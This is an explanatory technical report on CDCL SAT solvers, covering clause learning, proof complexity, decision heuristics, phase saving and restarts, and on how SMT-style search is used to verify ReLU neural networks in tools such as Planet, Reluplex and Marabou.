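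It is hard to predict which learned clauses will be useful. Bayardo and Schrag compared two rules for choosing which to keep. The first kept only clauses with at most a fixed number of literals. The second kept a clause of any length as long as no more than a fixed number of its variables had changed value since the solver learned it. On a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver succeeded in 21% of runs when it kept clauses of up to four literals, and in nearly all runs when it used the second rule with a limit of three changed variables. So a long clause can be worth keeping if it concerns the part of the search that the solver is in.

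In 2009 Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon proposed a measure that has become standard, and built the solver Glucose around it. They count the different decision levels among a clause's literals at the time the solver learns it. The learned clause ¬p ∨ t has literals from levels 4 and 1, so its count is two. A clause with ten literals from only two levels has the same count. They reasoned that variables from one level received their values together, after a single guess, and will probably do so again. A long clause with few levels may therefore need only a few guesses before it forces a value. Glucose never deletes clauses with a count of two, which are especially valuable because they link two such groups of variables directly.

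CaDiCaL and Kissat, two leading solvers today, still learn first-UIP clauses, minimise them, and use the number of decision levels in each clause to help decide which to keep.

### What learning adds in theory

Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, explains more generally why learning helps. Its results are mostly about unsatisfiable formulas, because a solver might guess a solution to a satisfiable one straight away, which makes it hard to prove that any method must be slow.

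A resolution proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is a list of clauses. Each is either part of the formula or the resolvent of two earlier clauses, and the last is the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true. The formula from the start of this report,

(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

has a short proof. Resolving the first two clauses on b gives a, resolving the last two on c gives ¬a, and resolving these two results gives the empty clause.

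The proof has the same shape as DPLL's search. DPLL tried both values of a and failed each time, and the clauses a and ¬a record the two failures. Buss and Nordström explain that any failed search without learning can be turned into a resolution proof with no more clauses than the search had steps. Such a proof is always tree-like, meaning that each derived clause is used only once, so a clause needed in two places must be derived twice. General resolution can reuse a derived clause any number of times. For some formulas, this makes the shortest general proof exponentially shorter than the shortest tree-like one, so no choice of guesses can make DPLL fast on them.

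Once the solver has learned a clause, it can reuse it. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2004), Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal began to work out how much this helps. They showed that any run of a clause-learning solver that ends in UNSAT can be converted efficiently into a general resolution proof, whatever the solver learns or guesses. CDCL therefore cannot be fast on an unsatisfiable formula that has no short resolution proof. One example is the pigeonhole formula, which encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of its unsatisfiability is exponentially long in n, so a solver needs techniques that go beyond resolution to refute it quickly.

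It was less clear whether CDCL could always match general resolution, because each of its derivations begins with a false clause and resolves it with one reason clause after another. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts* (2009) that this restriction lengthens proofs by at most a polynomial factor. They published a longer account in *On the power of clause-learning SAT solvers as resolution engines* (2011).

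The proof relies on the fact that a solver can benefit from a clause without learning it. A set of clauses absorbs a clause if, whenever all but one of the clause's literals are false, unit propagation on the set either makes the last literal true or finds a conflict. Adding the clause to the set would then make no difference to unit propagation. C1 to C4 do not absorb ¬p ∨ t. If p is true, propagation forces q, s, ¬r and then t, but if t is false, propagation does not force ¬p.

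The argument takes the clauses of a resolution proof in order and shows that the solver can absorb each one:

1. Suppose that the solver has absorbed two clauses, A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, and that their resolvent A ∨ B is next.
2. The solver guesses values that make the literals of A ∨ B false, one at a time.
3. If it succeeds for all of them, it reaches a conflict, because one absorbed clause requires x to be true and the other requires it to be false.
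4. It learns an asserting clause from the conflict, restarts, and tries again. Propagation now derives at least one more literal than before.
5. After a limited number of rounds, propagation no longer allows all the literals to be false, and the solver has absorbed A ∨ B.

The last step of the resolution proof combines a literal x with its negation. Once the solver has absorbed both, propagation finds a conflict without any guesses, which proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

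According to Vinyals and colleagues, this analysis gives at most about n⁴L steps for a formula with n variables and a resolution proof of length L, and later work lowered this to n³L. They also proved that some overhead is unavoidable, since solvers with standard learning schemes need proofs of quadratic length for some formulas that have resolution proofs of linear length.

The theorem assumes four things about the solver:

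- It learns asserting clauses.
- It restarts often, meaning that it undoes all its guesses but keeps its learned clauses.
- It always makes the right guesses.
- It never deletes a learned clause.

Real solvers meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the right guesses come from the short proof that the solver is trying to find. Buss and Nordström note that no algorithm can find short resolution proofs efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The theorem therefore shows that a fast run exists, but gives no reason to expect solvers' methods for choosing variables to find it.

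Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2011), in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*, replaced the perfect guesses with random ones. The price is a weaker result, which covers only formulas with a resolution proof in which no clause has more than k literals. With probability at least one half, a solver that guesses at random and restarts after every conflict proves such a formula unsatisfiable within

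16k(k + 1) · ln(16kn) · n²ᵏ⁺¹

conflicts. For a fixed k this is polynomial in n, which is remarkable for a solver that makes no attempt to look for short clauses. But the numbers are enormous. With 100 variables and k = 3, the bound is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ conflicts. Most of this is the cost of guessing at random, because the chance of hitting on a helpful series of k guesses may be as low as 1 in 4nᵏ. The bound does not explain why solvers often finish industrial problems with far more variables after a few million conflicts.

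Atserias and colleagues still require the solver to keep every clause, which is their least realistic assumption. Buss and Nordström report that deleting clauses as aggressively as modern solvers do can make the search exponentially longer, although the proofs use formulas designed for the purpose. Keeping only the short clauses does not avoid the problem, because a solver must learn and keep long clauses to solve some formulas quickly. It is also unknown whether restarts are necessary. Beame and colleagues showed that clause learning without restarts can give exponentially shorter proofs than tree-like resolution, but nobody has proved that it can match general resolution.

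## How does a SAT solver choose variables and values, and why does it restart?

When the clauses force nothing more, a SAT solver has to choose a variable to guess and a value to try first. It also has to decide when to drop all its guesses and restart. Bad choices can make the search far longer, but they don't make the answer wrong. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Better Decision Heuristics in CDCL through Local Search and Target Phases*, note that solvers propagate and learn in much the same way and differ mainly in how they guess and restart.

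In SAT papers, a variable's "phase" is the value that the solver tries first. This is unrelated to the phases of a ReLU neuron, so "preferred value" is a less confusing name.

### Which variable to guess

A popular rule before 2001 was to guess the literal that appeared in the most unsatisfied clauses. Those counts change with every assignment, so they take a lot of computation to maintain. For Chaff, Moskewicz and colleagues designed a rule that needs less computation, called VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum). Each literal has a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the solver adds a clause containing that literal. The solver guesses the unassigned literal with the highest counter, and from time to time it divides all the counters by a constant. The counters change only when there is a conflict, not with every assignment. Moskewicz and colleagues report that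 VSIDS made Chaff about ten times faster on the hardest problems and no slower on the easier ones.

Chaff's rule picked a variable and its value together. MiniSat and most later solvers keep one score per variable and choose the value separately. They raise the score of every variable in the clauses they resolve during conflict analysis, including variables that do not appear in the learned clause. In the usual update, described in lecture slides by Ganesh, the solver adds one to the score of each variable involved in the conflict, then multiplies all scores by a factor between 0 and 1.

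In the four-clause example, the conflict involved p, q, r, s and t. Suppose that a second conflict involves p, t and u, and a third involves u and w. With a factor of 0.5, the scores develop as follows:

| Variable | After conflict 1 | After conflict 2 | After conflict 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, t | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| q, r, s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| u | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If u has no value, the solver guesses its value next. The variable w took part in only one conflict, but it now ranks above p and t, which took part in two, because its conflict was the latest. Solvers normally use a factor much closer to 1, so that older conflicts lose weight more slowly.

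Multiplying every score is slow when a formula has a million variables. *Lecture 10*, from a course on SAT solving at the University of Freiburg, explains that this is why Chaff halved its scores only once every 256 conflicts. MiniSat leaves the old scores unchanged and makes each new increment larger. With increments of 1, 2 and 4 for the three conflicts, u gets 6, w gets 4, p and t get 3, and the others get 1. These are the scores in the last column multiplied by eight, so the ranking is the same, but the solver updates only the scores of the variables in each conflict.

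Some solvers instead move the variables of the latest learned clause to the front of a queue, and others rank variables by how often they contributed to learned clauses while they had a value. Biere and Fröhlich (2015) compared several such rules in *Evaluating CDCL Variable Scoring Schemes* and pointed out that all of them prefer variables from recent conflicts. Moskewicz and colleagues argue that this works because learned clauses drive the search on hard problems, and VSIDS in effect tries to satisfy the most recent ones.

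### Which value to try first

In 2005, MiniSat tried "false" first for every variable. Two years later, Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche introduced phase saving to CDCL solvers. The solver remembers the last value each variable had, whether guessed or forced, and tries that value first when it next guesses that variable. This requires only one stored value per variable.

They had noticed that a long backjump can throw away good work. Take a formula made of two parts with no variables in common:

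(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

(d ∨ e ∨ f) ∧ (d ∨ e ∨ ¬f)

Suppose the solver always tries "false" first. It makes d false at level 1. At level 2 it makes a false, which forces b to be true, and at level 3 it makes c false. All the clauses over a, b and c are now true. At level 4 it makes e false, which forces f to be true and makes the last clause false. The solver learns d ∨ e and jumps back to level 1, where the new clause forces e to be true. The jump also erases the values of a, b and c, even though they did not contribute to the conflict.

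If the solver now sets b to false again, a must be true, so c must be true, and ¬a ∨ ¬c fails. This conflict is in a part of the formula that the solver had already solved. With phase saving, the solver reuses its earlier values, with b true and a and c false, and there is no conflict.

If the saved values form a solution and the solver guesses according to them, it can guess the variables in any order. Propagation forces only values that hold in every solution compatible with the guesses so far, so it can never contradict the saved values. Cai and colleagues therefore consider the choice of value the most important choice on satisfiable formulas.

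Shaw and Meel (2020), in *Designing New Phase Selection Heuristics*, tested the solver that won the 2019 SAT Race on the competition's 400 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. It solved 237 problems when it used saved values and 222 when it chose values at random. Saved values helped with both satisfiable problems (140 against 133) and unsatisfiable ones (97 against 89).

That solver sometimes goes back only one level after a conflict, and saved values did not help with the guesses that followed such a step. It solved 239 problems when it used random values for those guesses and saved values for all others. Even with the opposite of the saved value for those guesses, it solved 235. This fits the original motivation for saving values, since going back one level erases little that the solver would need to recover.

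Phase saving keeps the solver near its last assignment, which isn't always a good one. Many current solvers also store the largest assignment they have reached without a conflict. In the scheme Cai and colleagues call target phases, the solver tries the values in that stored assignment first and replaces it whenever it reaches a larger one. If the stored assignment covers every variable, it satisfies the formula.

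Solvers also reset the saved values at intervals, which is called rephasing. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024) credits CaDiCaL with the idea, although *AutoSAT* (2024) notes that the older solvers PicoSAT and PrecoSAT already adjusted saved values at intervals. According to *Theory IsaSAT_Rephase*, part of the source code of IsaSAT, a solver with a machine-checked proof of correctness, the solver stores a "best" assignment alongside the target and returns to it at every other reset. At the other resets, it tries alternatives such as the original default values or their opposites. It also starts a new target from scratch at each reset.

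Cai and colleagues added local search as another source of values. It starts from a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses. If local search finds no solution, its best assignment becomes the CDCL solver's new preferred values. On recent competition problems, solvers with target phases and local search solve many more satisfiable formulas, but usually two or three fewer unsatisfiable ones. Cai and colleagues believe these techniques were the main reason for the jump in performance at the 2020 SAT Competition, where Kissat placed first.

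### Why starting again can be faster

Restarts come from the observation that the same solver can take seconds or hours on the same problem, depending on small details such as how it breaks ties. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) studied this by adding some randomness to the choice of variable and running solvers many times on one problem. On a sports scheduling problem with 12 teams, the share of runs that needed more than x backtracks fell roughly in proportion to x to the power of −0.7, so runs with ten times as many backtracks were only about five times as rare. In such a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very long runs dominate the average. With an exponent this small, the theoretical average is infinite, although a real search has a finite (if huge) maximum.

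There were also surprisingly many very short runs, which suggests stopping early and trying again. Gomes and colleagues did this on a delivery planning problem with 2,160 variables, using Satz, a fast DPLL solver without clause learning:

| Backtracks allowed per attempt | Attempts that succeeded | Average backtracks per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
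| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

The best limit was only 16 backtracks. More than 99% of attempts failed, but they were so short that the solver took 95 seconds on average, compared with 108 minutes for the original version without randomness.

Restarting also removes the heavy tail. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first k all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.009, the chance of needing more than 500 attempts, or 8,000 backtracks, is about 1%. Restarting helps less when there is no heavy tail. Gomes and colleagues found none on a block-stacking problem, where randomness and restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

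### When to restart

A solver facing a new problem does not know the best limit. Early CDCL solvers used a fixed number of conflicts: according to *Towards Ultra Rapid Restarts* (2014), 550 in BerkMin, 700 in zChaff and 16,000 in Siege. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman had proposed a sequence in 1993 that mixes short and long attempts:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

The solver multiplies each number by a fixed number of conflicts to get the length of an attempt. After every two attempts of the same length, it makes one twice as long. The seven terms above are four 1s, two 2s and one 4, so each length gets the same total effort. The sequence then repeats all seven terms, adds an 8, and continues this way. The solver therefore makes many short attempts but eventually makes one long enough for a problem that needs it.

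Luby and colleagues proved their restart sequence optimal, in a certain sense, for randomised algorithms whose running time is unpredictable and whose attempts are independent. *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* (2009) points out that the proof does not directly apply to solvers that keep learned clauses, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. The exact sequence may matter little in practice. *SAT solving techniques* (2018) cites tests in Glucose where restarting every 256 conflicts did about as well as Luby's sequence, while rules that reacted to the search did better.

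Glucose bases its restarts on the number of decision levels in its learned clauses. *Clause Vivification by Unit Propagation in CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018) describes the rule roughly as restarting when the recent average is high compared with the average over all learned clauses. If recent clauses average nine levels and the overall average is six, the solver restarts because its current path is producing clauses that will probably be of little use. Most solvers have adopted some version of this rule and may restart hundreds of times per second.

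Cai and colleagues argue that, on satisfiable formulas, such frequent restarts keep the solver working with short partial assignments, which makes it harder to reach a complete one. Kissat and CaDiCaL alternate between periods of Glucose-style and Luby-style restarts.

### What a restart keeps

A CDCL solver can restart hundreds of times per second without starting from scratch, because each restart erases only the current assignment and keeps the learned clauses, scores and saved values. Suppose the solver has guessed g, h, j and k, in that order, and their scores are now 9, 7, 3 and 2. Recent conflicts have raised the score of an unassigned variable, n, to 5. After a restart, the solver guesses g and h again, with the same values as before, and then guesses n instead of j.

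The restart has in effect moved n up to its proper place in the order. A solver can avoid repeating work by going back only to level 2, since it would restore the same assignments up to that level anyway. This shortcut is called trail reuse, and *CaDiCaL 2.0* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the solver's search techniques.

A solver that keeps restarting and deleting learned clauses may never finish. Chaff avoided this by gradually lengthening the time between restarts.

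A CDCL solver returns to almost the same place after a restart, so its restarts differ from the independent attempts that Gomes and colleagues studied, and they do not remove the variation in running time. In *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024) ran Kissat-MAB, the winner of the 2021 SAT Competition's main track, 100 times per problem with different initial variable orders. On satisfiable problems, about a quarter of the runs were at least twice as fast as the standard run, and another quarter took at least twice as long. On unsatisfiable problems, the figures were 2% and 8%.

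They then tested what happens if the solver occasionally forgets something when it restarts. These are the numbers of problems that Kissat-MAB solved, out of 400 from the 2020 competition:

| Forgotten at some restarts | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 121 | 272 |
| Variable scores | 159 | 122 | 281 |
| Saved values | 156 | 122 | 278 |
| Learned clauses | 158 | 109 | 267 |

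The gains are modest and probably overstated, since Zhang, Chen and Cai ran each version once per problem and reported the best of ten settings for how often to discard information. The gains also don't show that ordinary restarts should discard more. The version that discarded its scores typically did so only three times in a run, among thousands of ordinary restarts, and replacing all ordinary restarts with ones that discard information made performance much worse.

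The evidence for a loss from forgetting learned clauses is more convincing, because the loss appeared on unsatisfiable problems for all three solvers tested and in both competition years. Most of it came from forgetting a small group of clauses, those with at most three decision levels. When Kissat-MAB kept these and forgot the rest, it solved 120 unsatisfiable problems, one fewer than when it forgot nothing.

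## How does network verification become a search over ReLU phases?

A SAT solver can choose a phase for every neuron in a network, but it cannot check whether any input produces those phases, because that requires arithmetic. Verifiers combine SAT solving with arithmetic using a method from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). SMT is the problem of deciding whether a formula can be true when it mixes true-or-false variables with statements about, for example, real numbers. The "theory" is the set of rules for those statements.

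### A SAT solver and a theory solver

In the formula A ∧ B ∧ (C ∨ D), A stands for x ≥ 3, B for y ≥ 0, C for x + y ≤ 2, and D for some other statement. A SAT solver treats these as four unrelated letters and may well make A, B and C true. A second program, the theory solver, uses the statements the letters stand for. It finds that A and B imply x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts C, and returns the clause ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C. With this clause added, unit propagation makes C false and D true.

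*Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) describes this division of labour in general form and calls it DPLL(T), where T is the theory. The SAT solver handles every "or" in the formula and does no arithmetic. The theory solver receives only the literals that are currently true, so it never has to deal with alternatives. The same SAT solver can therefore be used with a different theory by replacing the theory solver.

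The simplest version lets the SAT solver find a complete assignment, checks it, and starts again if the check fails. Checking partial assignments during the search and jumping back after a conflict is much better than restarting. If the true literals imply another literal in the formula, the theory solver can also pass that literal to the SAT solver, which then doesn't have to guess it. This is called theory propagation. For formulas built from statements of the form a ≤ b + k, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues report that passing on every such literal usually speeds up the search by several orders of magnitude.

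The theory solver must justify its results so that the SAT solver can trace a conflict back to its causes. For each conflict, it must return a set of true literals that cannot hold together, and for each literal it propagates, it must be able to return the literals that imply it. It could always return the whole assignment, but the resulting clause would be about as useless as a full-path clause.

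### The loop in a verifier

In a ReLU verifier, the SAT solver's variables are the phases, and the theory solver knows the network's weights and the query. NeuralSAT and similar verifiers repeat these steps:

1. The SAT solver runs unit propagation on its clauses, which may fix more phases.
2. The theory solver checks whether any allowed input could satisfy the query with the phases fixed so far.
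3. If no input can, the verifier learns a clause, jumps back and returns to step 1. If there is no guess left to undo, the answer is UNSAT.
4. If the check succeeds, the theory solver looks for further phases that the bounds now force. If it finds any, the verifier returns to step 1.
5. If some phases are still open, the SAT solver guesses one and the verifier returns to step 1. If none is open, the answer is SAT.

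For the two-neuron network, Duong and colleagues start the SAT solver with only the clauses v3 ∨ ¬v3 and v4 ∨ ¬v4, which are true whatever the phases are. An industrial SAT problem may begin with millions of clauses that link its variables, but here all the links between neurons are in the weights, which only the theory solver can use, so unit propagation has no effect until the verifier learns its first clause.

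A verifier can sometimes answer SAT before it has fixed every phase. The theory solver's check usually produces concrete values for all the neurons. Marabou, a verifier described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), tests whether those values obey every ReLU whose phase is not yet fixed. If they do, it has found a counterexample.

### Exact with all phases, approximate with some

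Once every neuron has a phase, the theory solver runs a single linear program. The answer is exact, so it shows whether those phases allow a counterexample.

Halfway through the search, most neurons have no phase yet. The theory solver replaces each of their ReLUs with linear constraints that allow all its true behaviour and as little else as possible. Leaving these ReLUs out would also be safe but nearly useless, since their outputs could then take any value. The resulting linear problem is called a relaxation. If it has no solution, the real network has no counterexample in that branch, and the verifier can abandon it. If it has a solution, the real network may not be able to produce it, so the search has to continue.

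To build the relaxation, the theory solver needs limits on the neuron's weighted sum c, l ≤ c ≤ u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most 0, it can be treated as inactive. The remaining case is l < 0 < u. Plotted against c, the neuron's output d is then a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and climbs from there to (u, u). Linear constraints cannot describe a bent line, because whenever they allow two points, they also allow every point on the straight line between them. The smallest region with this property that contains the bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its three sides give the constraints

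d ≥ 0

d ≥ c

d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because d is the larger of 0 and c. The third is the side from (l, 0) to (u, u), which rises by u over a distance of u − l and so has slope u/(u − l). The bent line touches this side at both ends and lies below it in between.

The gap is widest at c = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). With u = 2, this upper limit falls from 4/3 to 0.4 when l rises from −4 to −0.5, so tighter bounds on a neuron's input make the relaxation more accurate.

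Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used the triangle relaxation in Planet, a verifier that combines MiniSat with a linear programming solver. Planet first uses interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper limits on each neuron's value from the limits on the previous layer. It then builds the relaxation, adds the query's condition on the output, and solves two linear programs per neuron to find that neuron's lowest and highest values. The new limits give smaller triangles, so Planet can repeat the process until the limits hardly change.

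### The two-neuron network: the inactive branch

In the two-neuron network, x3 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1), x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1. The query is whether x5 can exceed −0.25 when x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2.

At first no phase is fixed. By interval arithmetic, the input of x3 lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and the input of x4 between −4 and 2. So x3 is at least 0, x4 is at most 2, and x5 is at most −0 + 2 − 1 = 1, which doesn't rule out a counterexample. The bound is loose because x3 cannot be 0 when x4 is 2. The only input that makes x4 equal to 2 is x1 = 1, x2 = 2, which makes x3 equal to 1.5.

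The triangle relaxation does better because it keeps the connection to x1 and x2. For x4, with l = −4 and u = 2, the upper side is

x4 ≤ 2(x1 + x2 − 1 + 4)/6 = (x1 + x2 + 3)/3

Since x3 counts negatively towards x5, an upper bound on x5 needs the lower sides of its triangle, x3 ≥ 0 and x3 ≥ −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. Putting each of them into the formula for x5, together with the limit on x4, gives

x5 ≤ (x1 + x2)/3

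x5 ≤ (5x1 − x2)/6 − 1

Adding one third of the first inequality to two thirds of the second cancels x2 and leaves x5 ≤ 2(x1 − 1)/3. Since x1 is at most 1, x5 is at most 0.

This would prove x5 ≤ 0, the property that Duong and colleagues checked, without any guesses. It does not prove x5 ≤ −0.25, because the relaxation allows x5 = 0 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, with x3 = 0 and x4 = 1. In the real network, x4 = 0 and x5 = −1 at that input, so this point is not a counterexample.

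With the condition x5 > −0.25 included, Planet's repeated tightening would raise the lower limit on x4's input from −4 to −1.75, and a few more rounds would settle this small query without any splitting. Tightening alone rarely settles queries on large networks, so the run continues with the original limits.

The verifier must now guess a phase. Following the order in Duong and colleagues' run, it sets v4 to false at level 1, which makes x4's neuron inactive. Then x4 = 0 and x5 = −x3 − 1. Because x3 cannot be negative, x5 is at most −1, so no input in this branch satisfies the query.

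The verifier has fixed only one phase, v4, so v4 must have caused the conflict. It therefore learns the one-literal clause v4 and jumps back to level 0, where v4 becomes permanently true. It still has to search the branch where x4's neuron is active.

### Why a general SMT solver is not enough

General-purpose SMT solvers already contain a SAT solver and a theory solver for linear arithmetic, and they accept a ReLU written as "if c ≥ 0 then d = c, else d = 0". Before testing Reluplex on its full set of rules, Katz and colleagues tried these solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on two ACAS Xu networks. They used eight easy queries, each about whether one output could reach a certain value, and all eight were SAT. Each solver had four hours per query.

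| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |

General SMT solvers do not seem to have caught up since. In *Picid*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report that cvc5, the successor to CVC4, did not solve any ACAS Xu queries in two hours in preliminary runs. They give no further details.

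Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor performance to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact fractions, which are at least ten times slower than ordinary floating-point numbers. But exact arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, since Gurobi uses floating point and still failed on five queries. The encoding matters more, because the constraint puts no linear limit on d until the solver has chosen a branch of the "if". The theory solver may therefore find no conflict until the search has fixed nearly every relevant phase, and in the worst case it has to check all 2ⁿ combinations.

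Katz and colleagues' Gurobi encoding has a similar weakness. It represents each phase by a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses a very large constant M to switch constraints on and off. Gurobi begins by allowing the variable to take fractions between 0 and 1, so with M = 1,000, a neuron whose input is 0 may output as much as 500. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) replaces M with the neuron's own limits l and u, and allowing fractions then gives exactly the triangle.

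Ehlers tested how much the relaxation matters on 500 queries about a small network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. Adding Planet's linear constraints improved both greatly, and Gurobi was then a little faster than Planet on most queries. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from its relaxation, which a good optimiser could use just as well.

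Binarised networks avoid the problem because their weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or 1, so no real numbers pass between layers. Each neuron in effect counts how many of its inputs agree with their weights, and outputs 1 if the count reaches a threshold. Clauses can express this kind of condition, "at least k of these n literals are true". Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated networks and queries into CNF this way and gave them to ordinary SAT solvers. Every deduction then has a reason clause, so conflict analysis works unchanged. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, modified MiniSat to handle the counting conditions directly. Their system verified binarised networks hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verifiers handled real-valued networks of the same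 architecture. But these methods need a network trained in binarised form from the start, so they can't verify an existing ReLU network.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex avoids most of the case distinctions by postponing them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex starts with variable values that satisfy all the equations, although some values may lie outside their limits. It then moves one variable at a time back within its limits and adjusts others to keep the equations true.

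Katz and colleagues added a second kind of repair. They represent each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allow the two to disagree for a while. Their example is a network with one input v and two neurons, a = ReLU(v) and b = ReLU(−v), whose output is a + b. The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex solves it as follows:

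1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and raises a to 0.5 to match.
2. The first neuron now has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks its ReLU. Reluplex raises the neuron's input to 0.5.
3. That input has to equal v, so v becomes 0.5, and the second neuron's input becomes −0.5. Its output is 0, as it should be.

Everything now fits, and v = 0.5 is the counterexample. Reluplex never had to decide which neurons were active.

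Repairing one constraint can break another, and the repairs might go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits on a neuron only when its count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. They often saw that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds had fixed the phases of all the others.

The splits follow a scheme from *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2006). When a theory solver needs to distinguish cases, it sends the SAT solver a clause that lists them. The SAT solver chooses among them, so the theory solver needs no search of its own.

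Reluplex's main weakness is its relaxation. Bunel and colleagues note that for an open neuron it uses d ≥ 0, d ≥ c and d ≤ u, so the output can be as high as u even when the input is negative. On the two-neuron network this gives x5 ≤ 1, no better than interval arithmetic. They also show that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, an optimisation method that splits a problem into parts, computes a bound for each, and drops the parts whose bounds rule out a solution. As branch-and-bound methods, the two verifiers split the same way and differ mainly in how they compute bounds and look for counterexamples. Reluplex may find a counterexample early through its repairs, whereas Planet reports one only after fixing every phase.

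### Did the first verifiers learn clauses?

Later papers disagree about whether Planet and Reluplex benefit from clause learning. Bunel and colleagues write that both verifiers use conflict analysis to find combinations of splits that cannot work. Duong and colleagues write that both moved the case distinctions into the theory solver and so gave up the benefits of clause learning.

The original Planet paper shows that Duong and colleagues are wrong about Planet. Ehlers kept MiniSat's clause learning, and whenever the linear program had no solution, Planet added a conflict clause over the phases so that the solver would still have the reason after a restart. He also shortened these clauses, and mentions that Planet learned long clauses on a difficult query about handwritten digits.

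Reluplex analysed conflicts, as Bunel and colleagues say, but as far as its paper shows, it used the result only to decide how far to jump back. Katz and colleagues say that they implemented conflict analysis and backjumping, and give the example of a contradiction that appears after eight nested splits but results from the fifth. Reluplex can then undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once. But they never mention storing a clause, and they list "advanced conflict analysis techniques" as future work. Without stored clauses, Reluplex could try the same combination of phases again in another part of the search.

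Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not close this gap for years. It began as a new implementation of the same procedure, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes large changes. Marabou now computes fresh bounds for the whole network after every split. Instead of repairing ReLUs one by one, as Reluplex does, it adds up how far all the open ReLUs are from being satisfied and searches for values that bring this total to zero. If it has to split, it picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. It also splits by changing the bounds on existing variables instead of adding equations, which more than halved the running time of its simplex solver.

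With these changes, Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition and first among tools that ran without GPUs. Wu and colleagues still describe full clause learning as an "ongoing effort". Isac and colleagues added full clause learning in Picid by making Marabou the theory solver for CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL chooses the phases and stores the learned clauses, and Marabou checks the arithmetic.

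## How does fixing one neuron's phase determine others?

When a verifier fixes a neuron's phase, it gains a linear inequality that the inputs must satisfy. That inequality may leave another neuron with only one possible phase, which the verifier can then fix without guessing. In the two-neuron network, the verifier therefore doesn't need to guess the second neuron's phase.

### The two-neuron network: the active branch

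The verifier has ruled out the branch where x4's neuron is inactive and learned the clause v4, so unit propagation sets v4 to true at level 0. The query is still whether x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1 can exceed −0.25.

An active neuron's weighted sum cannot be negative, so x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be at least 0, up from its original lower bound of −2. The input to x3's neuron is −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which has a minimum of 0.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The neuron is therefore active for every input in this branch, and the verifier sets v3 to true, also at level 0.

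With x3 at least 0.5 and x4 at most 2, interval arithmetic gives x5 ≤ 0.5, which is too weak to finish the proof. But both phases are now fixed, so the output is exactly the formula from the first row of the earlier table, x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3. This is largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where it equals −0.5, so no input in the branch gives x5 > −0.25. This conflict occurs at level 0, with no guess left to undo, so the answer is UNSAT and the property is proved. The verifier made one guess and had to work through only one of the four phase combinations in full.

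NeuralSAT applies the same reasoning to every network. As Duong and colleagues describe it, the theory solver does the following after each decision:

1. It checks with a linear program that the phases fixed so far are consistent.
2. It uses their inequalities to tighten the limits on the inputs.
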